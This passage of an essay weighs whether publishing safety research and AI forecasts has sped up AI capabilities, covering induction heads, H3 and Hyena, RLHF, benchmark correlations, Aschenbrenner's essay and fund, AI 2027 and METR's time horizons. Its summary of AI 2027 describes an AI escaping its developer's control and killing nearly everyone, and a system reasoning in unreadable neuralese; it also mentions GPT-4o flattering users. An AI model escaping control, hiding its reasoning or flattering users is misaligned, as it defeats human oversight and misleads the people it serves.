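The case suggests that leaving out the code protects less than an author might hope. A safety researcher who reports that a certain kind of memory greatly improved an agent, but withholds the method, still tells developers that the search for it is worth funding. OpenAI's announcement was more persuasive than most such reports would be, because the company was well known and anyone with a subscription could try the model. Developers have much less reason to believe an unknown researcher who reports a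 result but keeps the method secret.

### AI agents as testers of ideas

Developers ignore vague ideas partly because skilled people have to spend time making them specific. AI agents that write code and run experiments could change this. The newsletter Import AI (August 2026) described Faraday, an AI scientist that the startup Inherent made by further training an open-weight model. Faraday supervises a frontier model, and the newsletter reported early signs of research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking. That is relevant to choosing among ideas, but it doesn't show that an agent can turn a loose forecast from a forum post into a better AI system, so the effect on publication risk is so far an inference.

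Suppose a forecast is loose enough to fit 50 different designs. If an engineer took a week to write each one, at $5,000 a week, writing them all would cost $250,000, and few managers would approve that for a stranger's idea. If an agent could write each one for $50, and a small training run cost another $200, testing all 50 would cost $12,500, most of it for computing power. Agents would therefore help most with ideas that can be tested in small runs, and much less with ideas that need very large ones.

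If agents make testing easier, the formula's expected speed-up grows most for ideas that are unlikely to be tested now. A tested change published with code already has a 50 per cent chance of being tested again, so agents could at most double its expected speed-up. The theorem's chance of being tested could rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, which would raise its expected speed-up from about 0.1 days to 1.1 days. Publishing ready-made code would add less risk than it does now, because anybody could get code from a description.

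Agents may also shorten the lead time that publishing gives. An agent that can search old papers and test what it finds might find the idea without the author's help. If agents made a test ten times as likely but cut the lead time to a tenth, the expected speed-up from publishing would stay the same. AI development would be faster, but mostly because of the agents rather than the author's decision to publish.

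Cheap tests would still produce many false successes. If each of 50 useless designs had a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, two or three would seem to work on average. Nguyen points out that comparisons between algorithms depend heavily on the settings researchers choose, which makes such mistakes more likely. Somebody would have to repeat the promising results at a larger scale, and would need good judgement to choose which ones to fund.

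Agents would have trouble checking a missing piece of a brain-like paradigm, for the reason Byrnes gives in the rocket analogy. An agent could build the piece overnight and find that no score had changed. It would have to try many pieces together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 candidate theories for each of four parts of the cortex, there are 810,000 combinations, and testing them all at $250 each would cost about $200 million. Most research groups couldn't afford that, but a large AI company could. A published forecast that correctly ruled out most of the candidates would make the search much cheaper.

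## Whether safety research has sped up AI in the past

When AI developers cite safety research, they may mean that it changed their design, or only that it helps explain why the design works. Research that did change a design sped up AI only if the design made better systems and nobody else would soon have had the same idea. Few cases are documented well enough to check all this. The clearest one starts at Anthropic in 2022, with research on how language models use the text they are given.

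### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is a study of a kind of attention head that continues repeated patterns.

Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An earlier head has already marked each token with the one before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head finds the token marked with "cat" and makes the model more likely to write "sat" next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

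Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without changing its weights. They analysed 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational.

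Later experiments support the result for small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance without their induction heads, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but still beat chance.

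Olsson and colleagues had safety reasons for this work. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long prompt, and dangerous abilities might appear as suddenly as in-context learning does. Their paper did not propose a better architecture.

### How H3 and Hyena used the idea

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computing. Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, wrote in March 2023 that it had been working on longer texts for two years. One of its approaches was the state space model, which keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token:

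new memory = A × old memory + B × new token

Training determines the values of A and B. With this method, processing 10,000 tokens takes only about 13 times as much computing as processing 1,000, but state space models were worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave existing state space models two small tests that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number paired with "a". The models did poorly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to pass both tests.

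H3 has a short memory for the latest tokens and a long memory that can last for the whole text. When "2" arrives, H3 multiplies it by a signal from the short memory that shows whether the previous token was "a". If it was, "2" enters the long memory. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the "2".

The table gives accuracy on the two tests and perplexity on ordinary web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

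| Model | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

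H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and attention did better than the transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and attention did almost as well, although Gated State Spaces alone had failed the induction test. In models with two attention layers, using H3 instead of Gated State Spaces for the other layers lowered perplexity by only 0.2.

The H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. This speedup comes from the fixed-size memory, which earlier state space models already had.

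*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) then removed attention altogether. Its Hyena layer replaces H3's memories with long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, and a small neural network produces the weights. The layer alternates these convolutions with multiplications like those in H3. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 per cent less computing. The layer ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but no faster on texts shorter than about 6,000 tokens.

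Interpretability gave these researchers a way to compare designs with little computing power. In the blog post announcing Hyena, Poli and colleagues write that they found their breakthrough by scaling down the problem. They used tests that ran in a few minutes on ordinary hardware, and the differences between designs on these tests resembled those in full language models.

Poli and colleagues say their work would not have been possible without earlier models for long sequences, earlier work on convolutions, and interpretability research, in that order. A forum post quoted their sentence as evidence of interpretability's influence but left out the first two.

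### What others were doing, and what became of the designs

Anthropic's research probably influenced H3's design. The Stanford group could have tested its models without that research, because the associative recall test comes from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks. But S4D scored 86 per cent on that test and only 36 per cent on the induction test, so Anthropic's research made the weakness much easier to see. It also gave a reason to think the weakness mattered for language.

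Research on induction heads is much less likely to have helped models handle long texts sooner. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues noted in *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (2023) that Anthropic already offered a model that could read 100,000 tokens and that MosaicML had extended a transformer to 65,000. Hazy Research had also developed FlashAttention, which doesn't depend on induction heads and computes ordinary attention faster by making better use of a chip's memory. The laboratory had heard that OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were using it.

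The 2023 forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that the H3 and Hyena architectures would "probably not shorten AI timelines much", because architectures of this type seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author still took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously after reading the papers on them. Concern about H3 also helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write advice on when to publish such research.

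The prediction was right about H3 and Hyena, but the line of research continued. Together AI, a company that worked with the Stanford laboratory, built StripedHyena by combining parts of Hyena and transformers. In December 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead designers, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, which builds on the H3 layer. They checked it with an induction test. By 2025 IBM and Nvidia had released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention, and the Arc Institute had trained a DNA model based on a successor to StripedHyena.

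By 2026 H3's descendants were used mainly in hybrids like these, which companies use largely because they handle long texts cheaply. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) still described transformers as the dominant architecture for language. The leading companies keep most details of their models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use a descendant of H3.

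### Whether interpretability has had almost no capabilities externalities

One participant in a forum debate argued that interpretability research had contributed "pretty much zero" to AI capabilities, and challenged a critic to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that it had decisively influenced. Another participant named Hyena, a language model architecture. Interpretability research did influence Hyena, but Hyena set a record only among models without attention.

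Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, thinks there are many examples of interpretability research improving AI models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts mentions H3, a related model called BASED, and 2013 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. Zeiler and Fergus worked out how to display what each layer of an image classifier responded to. They saw that the first layers were missing detail, made the filters smaller, and got a state-of-the-art classifier. In a more recent case, researchers found that image transformers were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space. They added blank "register" tokens for this purpose, and the models improved.

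Potts also cites positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Researchers studied why the original encodings worked badly on long texts and found better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. This is his best example of a lasting improvement to leading language models, but he calls it interpretability only "in a broad sense".

These examples refute the claim that interpretability has never improved AI. They are weaker evidence that safety research has sped it up, because Zeiler and Fergus wanted better image recognition, and most work on positional encodings also aimed at performance. Of Potts's examples, the research on induction heads was most clearly motivated by safety. Potts was also defending his field against the charge that it is useless, so he had a reason to be generous with credit.

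Commenters on the 2023 forum post drew different lessons from the shortage of big successes. One knew of several papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but knew of no such improvement that had reached the best models. The commenter added that few improvements of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

A second commenter replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. More papers had used it to improve capabilities than to improve safety, and the commenter expected this to continue because capabilities research is easier and has more people. Another participant countered that developers who already have many ways to improve a model may gain little from one more, while alignment researchers with no workable method could gain a lot from their first. Potts agrees that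 the safety benefits have been small so far. He notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people found the problem by watching its behaviour, and that interpretability played no part as far as the public knows.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Alignment researchers have had a much larger effect on products through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use the second model's scores as rewards to train the first.

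Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the language model alignment team. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, released that November.

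The company that developed RLHF used it in a very successful product. People still disagree about how much RLHF contributed to that success and how soon someone else would have done the same.

In January 2023, Christiano published *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which defended his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have humans judge its actions and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people find it hard to judge consequences and an AI might behave well until it was able to do harm. He also rejected the idea that all progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment.

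Christiano thought the effect on AI companies' revenue was small. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and developers could fix the most obvious faults in other ways. His argument about overhangs also implies that if companies had taken longer to make their models useful, they would have had more easy gains left to make later.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled by the post's view of RLHF's impact, given ChatGPT's recent success. The critic thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an investment of about $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

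The critic's comparison overstates RLHF's effect. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model than the original GPT-3 and put it on a free website that anyone could use. OpenAI had been selling access to instruction-following models since January 2022 without setting off a comparable race. Some of the $10 billion effect, if that figure is right, must be due to the website and the better underlying model.

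But Christiano probably underestimated how useful the method was to companies. They kept training chatbots on preferences long after they could have switched to imitation alone. Even DeepSeek ended R1's training with a round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful. Companies also needed staff and software for reinforcement learning on language models before they could build reasoning models like R1, and work on RLHF may have provided both. Neither side could consider this in January 2023, because reasoning models didn't exist yet.

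The case for a small effect is stronger if others would soon have developed RLHF. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay thought someone else probably would have. The participant believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so the participant thought he would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. If developers had never adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

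This argument is plausible for 2022, but Schulman worked at the same company as Christiano, and nobody can know what would have happened at OpenAI without the alignment team's earlier experiments. If another team would have released an equally good chatbot a year later, the early work only brought the investment forward by about a year, though that could still be a substantial speed-up. The same participant thought the best argument against the early work was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. If so, alignment researchers gained less from starting early than they had hoped.

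### Chain of thought

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argues that it is hard for anyone to speed up a simple idea. His example is chain of thought, which people discovered repeatedly within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. He also doubts that tools for building agents depended on any one person, because several groups developed them separately and they became popular before they worked well.

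Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described something similar much earlier. He says his 2016 plan for building safe AI had models solve harder problems by breaking them into parts and reasoning in steps. But AI Dungeon players and early GPT-3 users found the technique by experiment, without needing his plan, so he probably didn't cause the discovery even though he published first.

People discovered the technique quickly, but it took longer to spread. Google researchers published the best-known paper on it in January 2022, about a year and a half after the first examples. They found that it raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model, from about 18 to 57 per cent on school mathematics problems. Many developers took it up only after this paper. If a safety researcher had published a similarly convincing demonstration in 2020, those developers could have adopted the technique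 a year or more earlier, but only if their models were large enough to benefit. EleutherAI's reported secrecy can't have delayed the technique by much, because users were already discussing it in public.

### How closely safety benchmarks track general ability

RLHF helped developers partly because people prefer more capable assistants. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this overlap between safety and capability is by testing whether models with higher scores on safety benchmarks were just more capable.

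The researchers collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models, and they used it as a measure of general ability. They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means they are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

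| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
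| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability, and found it hard to tell in advance which ones would. For instance, more capable models had better moral knowledge but were also more likely to flatter the user.

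The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident in every answer and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of the error in a model's probabilities, also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. On right-or-wrong questions this term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second gets a much better score. In the study, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, while the correlation for calibration error alone was only 20.1 per cent.

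These correlations don't show that safety research made AI more capable, because they would also appear if companies trained larger models for commercial reasons and safety scores rose as a result. To find out whether a safety method improves capabilities, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

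The study suggests how safety research could advance AI capabilities as a side effect. The easiest way for a safety researcher to raise a model's TruthfulQA score may be to make the model more capable in general. Ren and colleagues think this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers increasingly use the term for methods that check a model's reasoning step by step and for work on improving its mathematics.

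### Where the largest gains came from

Studies of overall AI progress can show how much safety research could have contributed to it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that developers could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computing.

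They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the one from moving to transformers, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their effects partly overlapped.

Two changes became more valuable as models grew. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The other was a correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Developers call it the move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling. Gundlach and colleagues projected their results to the amount of computing used in 2023:

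| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Neither of the two big changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, came from safety research. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation, and DeepMind worked out Chinchilla scaling in 2022 to get better models from the same amount of computing. Several of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the 2020 paper behind Kaplan scaling later founded Anthropic, but the paper was about how to predict and improve performance.

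Notable developers' computing budgets for training have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Hyena's 20 per cent saving, a 1.25-fold gain, equals about two months of that growth, while the 352-fold gain from transformers equals about four years. Two months is probably an overestimate, because Hyena saves the computing that attention uses to compare tokens, which is a smaller share of the total in larger models processing texts of the same length.

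The 352-fold figure is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues projected far beyond their data. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and they suggest that better training data or many small improvements might explain the difference. They didn't test changes after 2023, including reasoning models' reinforcement learning, which may have built on RLHF.

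*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements in algorithms have mostly favoured large-scale training. If this continues, few organisations could benefit fully from a published architecture, mostly the companies already leading the field.

Gains that depend on scale would also make dangerous ideas harder to recognise. In the small-scale experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, and the gap kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. A safety researcher who tested a new architecture on a small model, saw little gain and published it could be giving the largest companies a much bigger improvement than the test suggested.

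## Whether published forecasts attract money and competitors

A bare forecast that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2030 can speed up AI development by drawing attention to it, even though, unlike research on induction heads and RLHF, it gives developers nothing to build. An investor may buy shares in AI companies, a government may start its own programme, and a company that had ignored the field may decide to enter it.

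The harm from publishing a design idea is limited by how much sooner developers get the idea than they otherwise would have. A forecast can also do harm by attracting attention, and how much depends on how many people with money or power it newly convinces and what they do as a result.

A small rise in enthusiasm buys little time, because developers' computing budgets for training already grow about 4.1-fold a year. If a forecast raised every budget by a fraction *x*, once, developers would reach each level of computing earlier by

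365 × ln(1 + *x*) / ln(4.1) days.

A one-off 1 per cent rise in budgets puts developers two and a half days ahead, and a 10 per cent rise puts them 25 days ahead. A lasting change in the growth rate matters more. If budgets grew 4.5-fold a year instead, developers would reach the level they had expected after three years nearly ten weeks early.

In 2025, a critic warned that tariffs could make an AI data centre 15 to 17 per cent more expensive. The AI Futures Project used similar reasoning to reply that this might delay AGI by a few months at most, because the computing power used for the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year. By the same logic, if publicity raised all budgets by a one-time 16 per cent, it would bring AI forward by less than six weeks.

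### "Situational Awareness" and secrecy about methods

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. He cited the steady gains from more computing power and better algorithms to argue that AGI could arrive around 2027, with superintelligence soon after.

In one chapter, Aschenbrenner called for extreme secrecy. He thought that stealing American companies' algorithms would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He wanted researchers to be intensively vetted and to work in secure government-style facilities, with data centres cut off from the internet. Yet in the same chapter he publicly wrote that superintelligence would be "utterly decisive in international military competition". A government that believed him would have a reason to spend heavily on AI, even if secrecy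 made it harder to copy American companies' methods.

Aschenbrenner also named the methods he expected to come next, including reinforcement learning, self-play and synthetic data. His essay appeared three months before OpenAI announced o1, but it probably gave developers little lead time, because DeepSeek had already published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), a governance expert says that Aschenbrenner took "common wisdom" inside the leading companies and packaged it well. If so, almost any effect the essay had on the pace of AI came from the attention it drew.

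### The investment fund

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, around the time he published the essay. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. At its peak in 2026 it had $45 billion, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026).

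These figures overstate how much money the forecast attracted. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors. The rest of the $45 billion must have come from rising prices, borrowing or later investors. Some early backers also knew Aschenbrenner before the essay. Patrick Collison reportedly met him in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading a blog post in 2023. But Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put his own money into the fund and now advises it, told Goldman he found the essay "provocative".

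The Free Press reported that other investors studied the fund's regulatory filings so they could copy its purchases. Duncan described an earlier incident in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 caused a panic over AI shares. A large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Duncan has an interest in the fund's reputation, so this story is weaker evidence than the filings.

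AI developers received much less money than the fund's size suggests. Fortune (2026) described the fund's large holdings in March 2026, which included the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, the computing provider CoreWeave and the crypto-mining firm Cipher Mining. When a fund buys existing shares, its money goes to the previous owners. The companies benefit indirectly if a higher share price lets them raise money more cheaply, but nobody has measured that effect for this fund.

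The Situational Awareness fund's stake in Anthropic is closer to direct support, though the fund may also have bought some or all of it from earlier shareholders. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated the stake at $5 billion in November 2026, when Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of the company, and other investors would probably have bought it if the fund had not.

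The fund also shows how this kind of attention can reverse. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When memory-chip shares fell by about 30 per cent in July 2026, banks demanded more collateral, and he sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. The investment firm Citadel then bought most of his public holdings at a discount of more than 10 per cent. During those weeks the fund probably made it harder for the companies he favoured to raise money. By the end of September the fund had bought back into the sector, with more than $440 million in the AI cloud company SharonAI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

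### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China asked Congress, as its first recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the project first claim on chips, data centres and other supplies.

Many people saw Aschenbrenner's influence in the commission's recommendation. He had compared the AI race to the original Manhattan Project, and officials had been passing his essay around. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, and the essay brought the idea to a wider public. The commission's report doesn't settle the question. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay from the same week, notes that the report's 800 pages apparently mention neither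 AGI nor a Manhattan Project anywhere else, and suggests that someone may have inserted the recommendation to test public reaction.

The essay may therefore have influenced the commission, but its effect on government action is harder to find. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, found that his predictions about computing and energy had been more accurate than those about politics. The government had not taken over the leading AI companies and had loosened export controls, although he had expected more security.

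Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Goldman he worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner did not agree with them. Two months after the essay appeared, however, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

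### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow AI development in time to prevent that.

The scenario includes more design detail than a forecast of dates alone would. OpenBrain trains its second major system on a growing range of games, programming problems and research tasks, and updates the system's weights every day, so training never really finishes. A later system reasons in neuralese instead of readable text. Another method in the scenario has a model work on a problem at great length, then trains the model to reach the same answer quickly.

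A developer could have found all of these ideas in earlier publications. Researchers at Meta had published an experiment with a form of neuralese in December 2024, and Christiano had proposed a version of the last method years before. The scenario might still have helped a developer choose among them, since more than 100 people, many with relevant expertise, commented on a draft. There is no public sign that it did, and the companies that METR asked about neuralese said they did not use it.

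The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to *AI 2027* in the first few weeks, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the forecast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

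Some readers concluded from that answer that the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw AI mainly as a race. Others thought it remarkable that he would discuss a pause at all. Officials in Washington had worried about competition with China for more than a decade, so his concern about China can't be attributed to *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo worries most about investors. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), he said AI companies might use the scenario in their pitches to raise more money and go faster, and might cite it to justify cutting corners on safety. He gave no example of a company that had done so. As his group noted elsewhere, investors had already valued Safe Superintelligence, a company without a product, at $30 billion, so those investors did not need a scenario to persuade them.

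### METR's measure of task length

In March 2025, METR published a simple way to track AI progress. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which tasks each model could complete. They fitted a curve to estimate what METR calls each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

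In simplified form, the curve for a task of length *t* is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and *k* equal to 1, a model has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task. This is close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study.

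METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in just over three years. If it doubled every four months, as it seemed to in the most recent data, that growth would take less than two years. Extending the trend thus turns a measurement of existing models into a timeline forecast.

The AI Futures Project did this in one of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, and allowed for the doublings to get faster. A critic pointed out that the group's model would predict AGI within a few years even if progress had started from "a sloth with an abacus". The group admitted that it had implemented this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said it had relied more on a separate forecast.

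Developers and investors use the measure too. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included METR's estimate of the model's horizon, a little over two hours. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the seven-month doubling in an essay that urged founders to build products around long-running agents.

Sequoia was already a major investor in AI, so citing the measure doesn't prove that it invested more because of it. The measure plausibly helps firms like Sequoia persuade others, because "doubling every seven months" is easier to put in a pitch than a collection of benchmark scores. That phrase also leaves out the 50 per cent failure rate. One critic of *AI 2027* argued that even 80 per cent reliability would be "shockingly unreliable" for a system working without supervision.

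The measure can also reassure people. If time horizons stopped growing, METR's results would give investors an early reason to spend less. A forecast based on argument, like *Situational Awareness*, isn't updated with new measurements in this way.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI publishes figures on the computing power, training data and money that go into AI. Open Philanthropy has provided much of its funding. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces where developers can train AI agents. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as aiming for a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Mechanize started with software engineering.

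The announcement angered many people who worry about AI risk. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) recounts that critics publicly attacked Besiroglu for the plan to replace all human workers. *You Better Mechanize* described the move as a pivot away from work at an AI safety organisation. Some critics accused the founders of using Open Philanthropy's money to develop a business idea. Others asked what Epoch had told its donors. These critics showed that Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, but not that it had funded Mechanize.

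The case is good evidence that people who measure and forecast AI can take their expertise into capabilities work. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing, because Besiroglu and his colleagues would have learned the same things if Epoch had kept its data private. Secrecy might even have made their knowledge more valuable to investors. Mechanize's first investors included Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison, who had also backed Aschenbrenner's fund. That they financed several ventures based on fast progress suggests that they already expected it.

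Epoch's public data may have helped convince investors or people at AI companies, but nobody has traced an investment to it. Researchers who study risk and policy use the same data.

### GPT-3 and the companies that followed

Rivals' reactions are easier to observe after a company publishes a working system. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and in 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier examined how other developers came to have similar models. According to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, Cottier found that OpenAI's release probably sped up the spread of such models by creating publicity, revealing algorithmic insights and contributing to the growth of open-source tools.

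The South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model similar in size to GPT-3, about a year after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind described its larger model, Gopher, after 19 months. After two years, Meta released OPT-175B, which it built to match GPT-3 and shared with researchers.

Cottier could compare known companies, named models and dates, which isn't possible for the pitches that Kokotajlo fears. But GPT-3 influenced rivals through both routes at once. They learned from its paper how large the model was and roughly how OpenAI had trained it, and they saw from its abilities that the expense was worthwhile. Nobody can tell from the delays how much each contributed, or when DeepMind and the others would have built such models anyway.

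The case is probably a high estimate of what a forecast could do just by attracting attention, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could try it, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* has to trust its authors' judgement. Even with a paper to follow, Meta needed two years, because experienced engineers and large computing clusters take time to acquire, even with money and interest.

### A model of the race

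Emery-Xu, Park and Trager used a mathematical model to study whether competitors behave more safely when they know one another's capabilities. In the model, two competitors are developing a technology that would give the winner a sudden economic or geopolitical advantage. Each can improve its chances of winning by neglecting safety, which makes a disaster more likely. The researchers compare what happens when nobody knows either competitor's capabilities, when each competitor knows only its own, and when both competitors' capabilities are public.

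The result depends on decisiveness, meaning how strongly greater capability determines who wins. At zero decisiveness, both competitors have an equal chance regardless of effort. As decisiveness rises, the more capable one becomes more likely to win. A standard formula for contests, which may differ from theirs in detail, makes this concrete:

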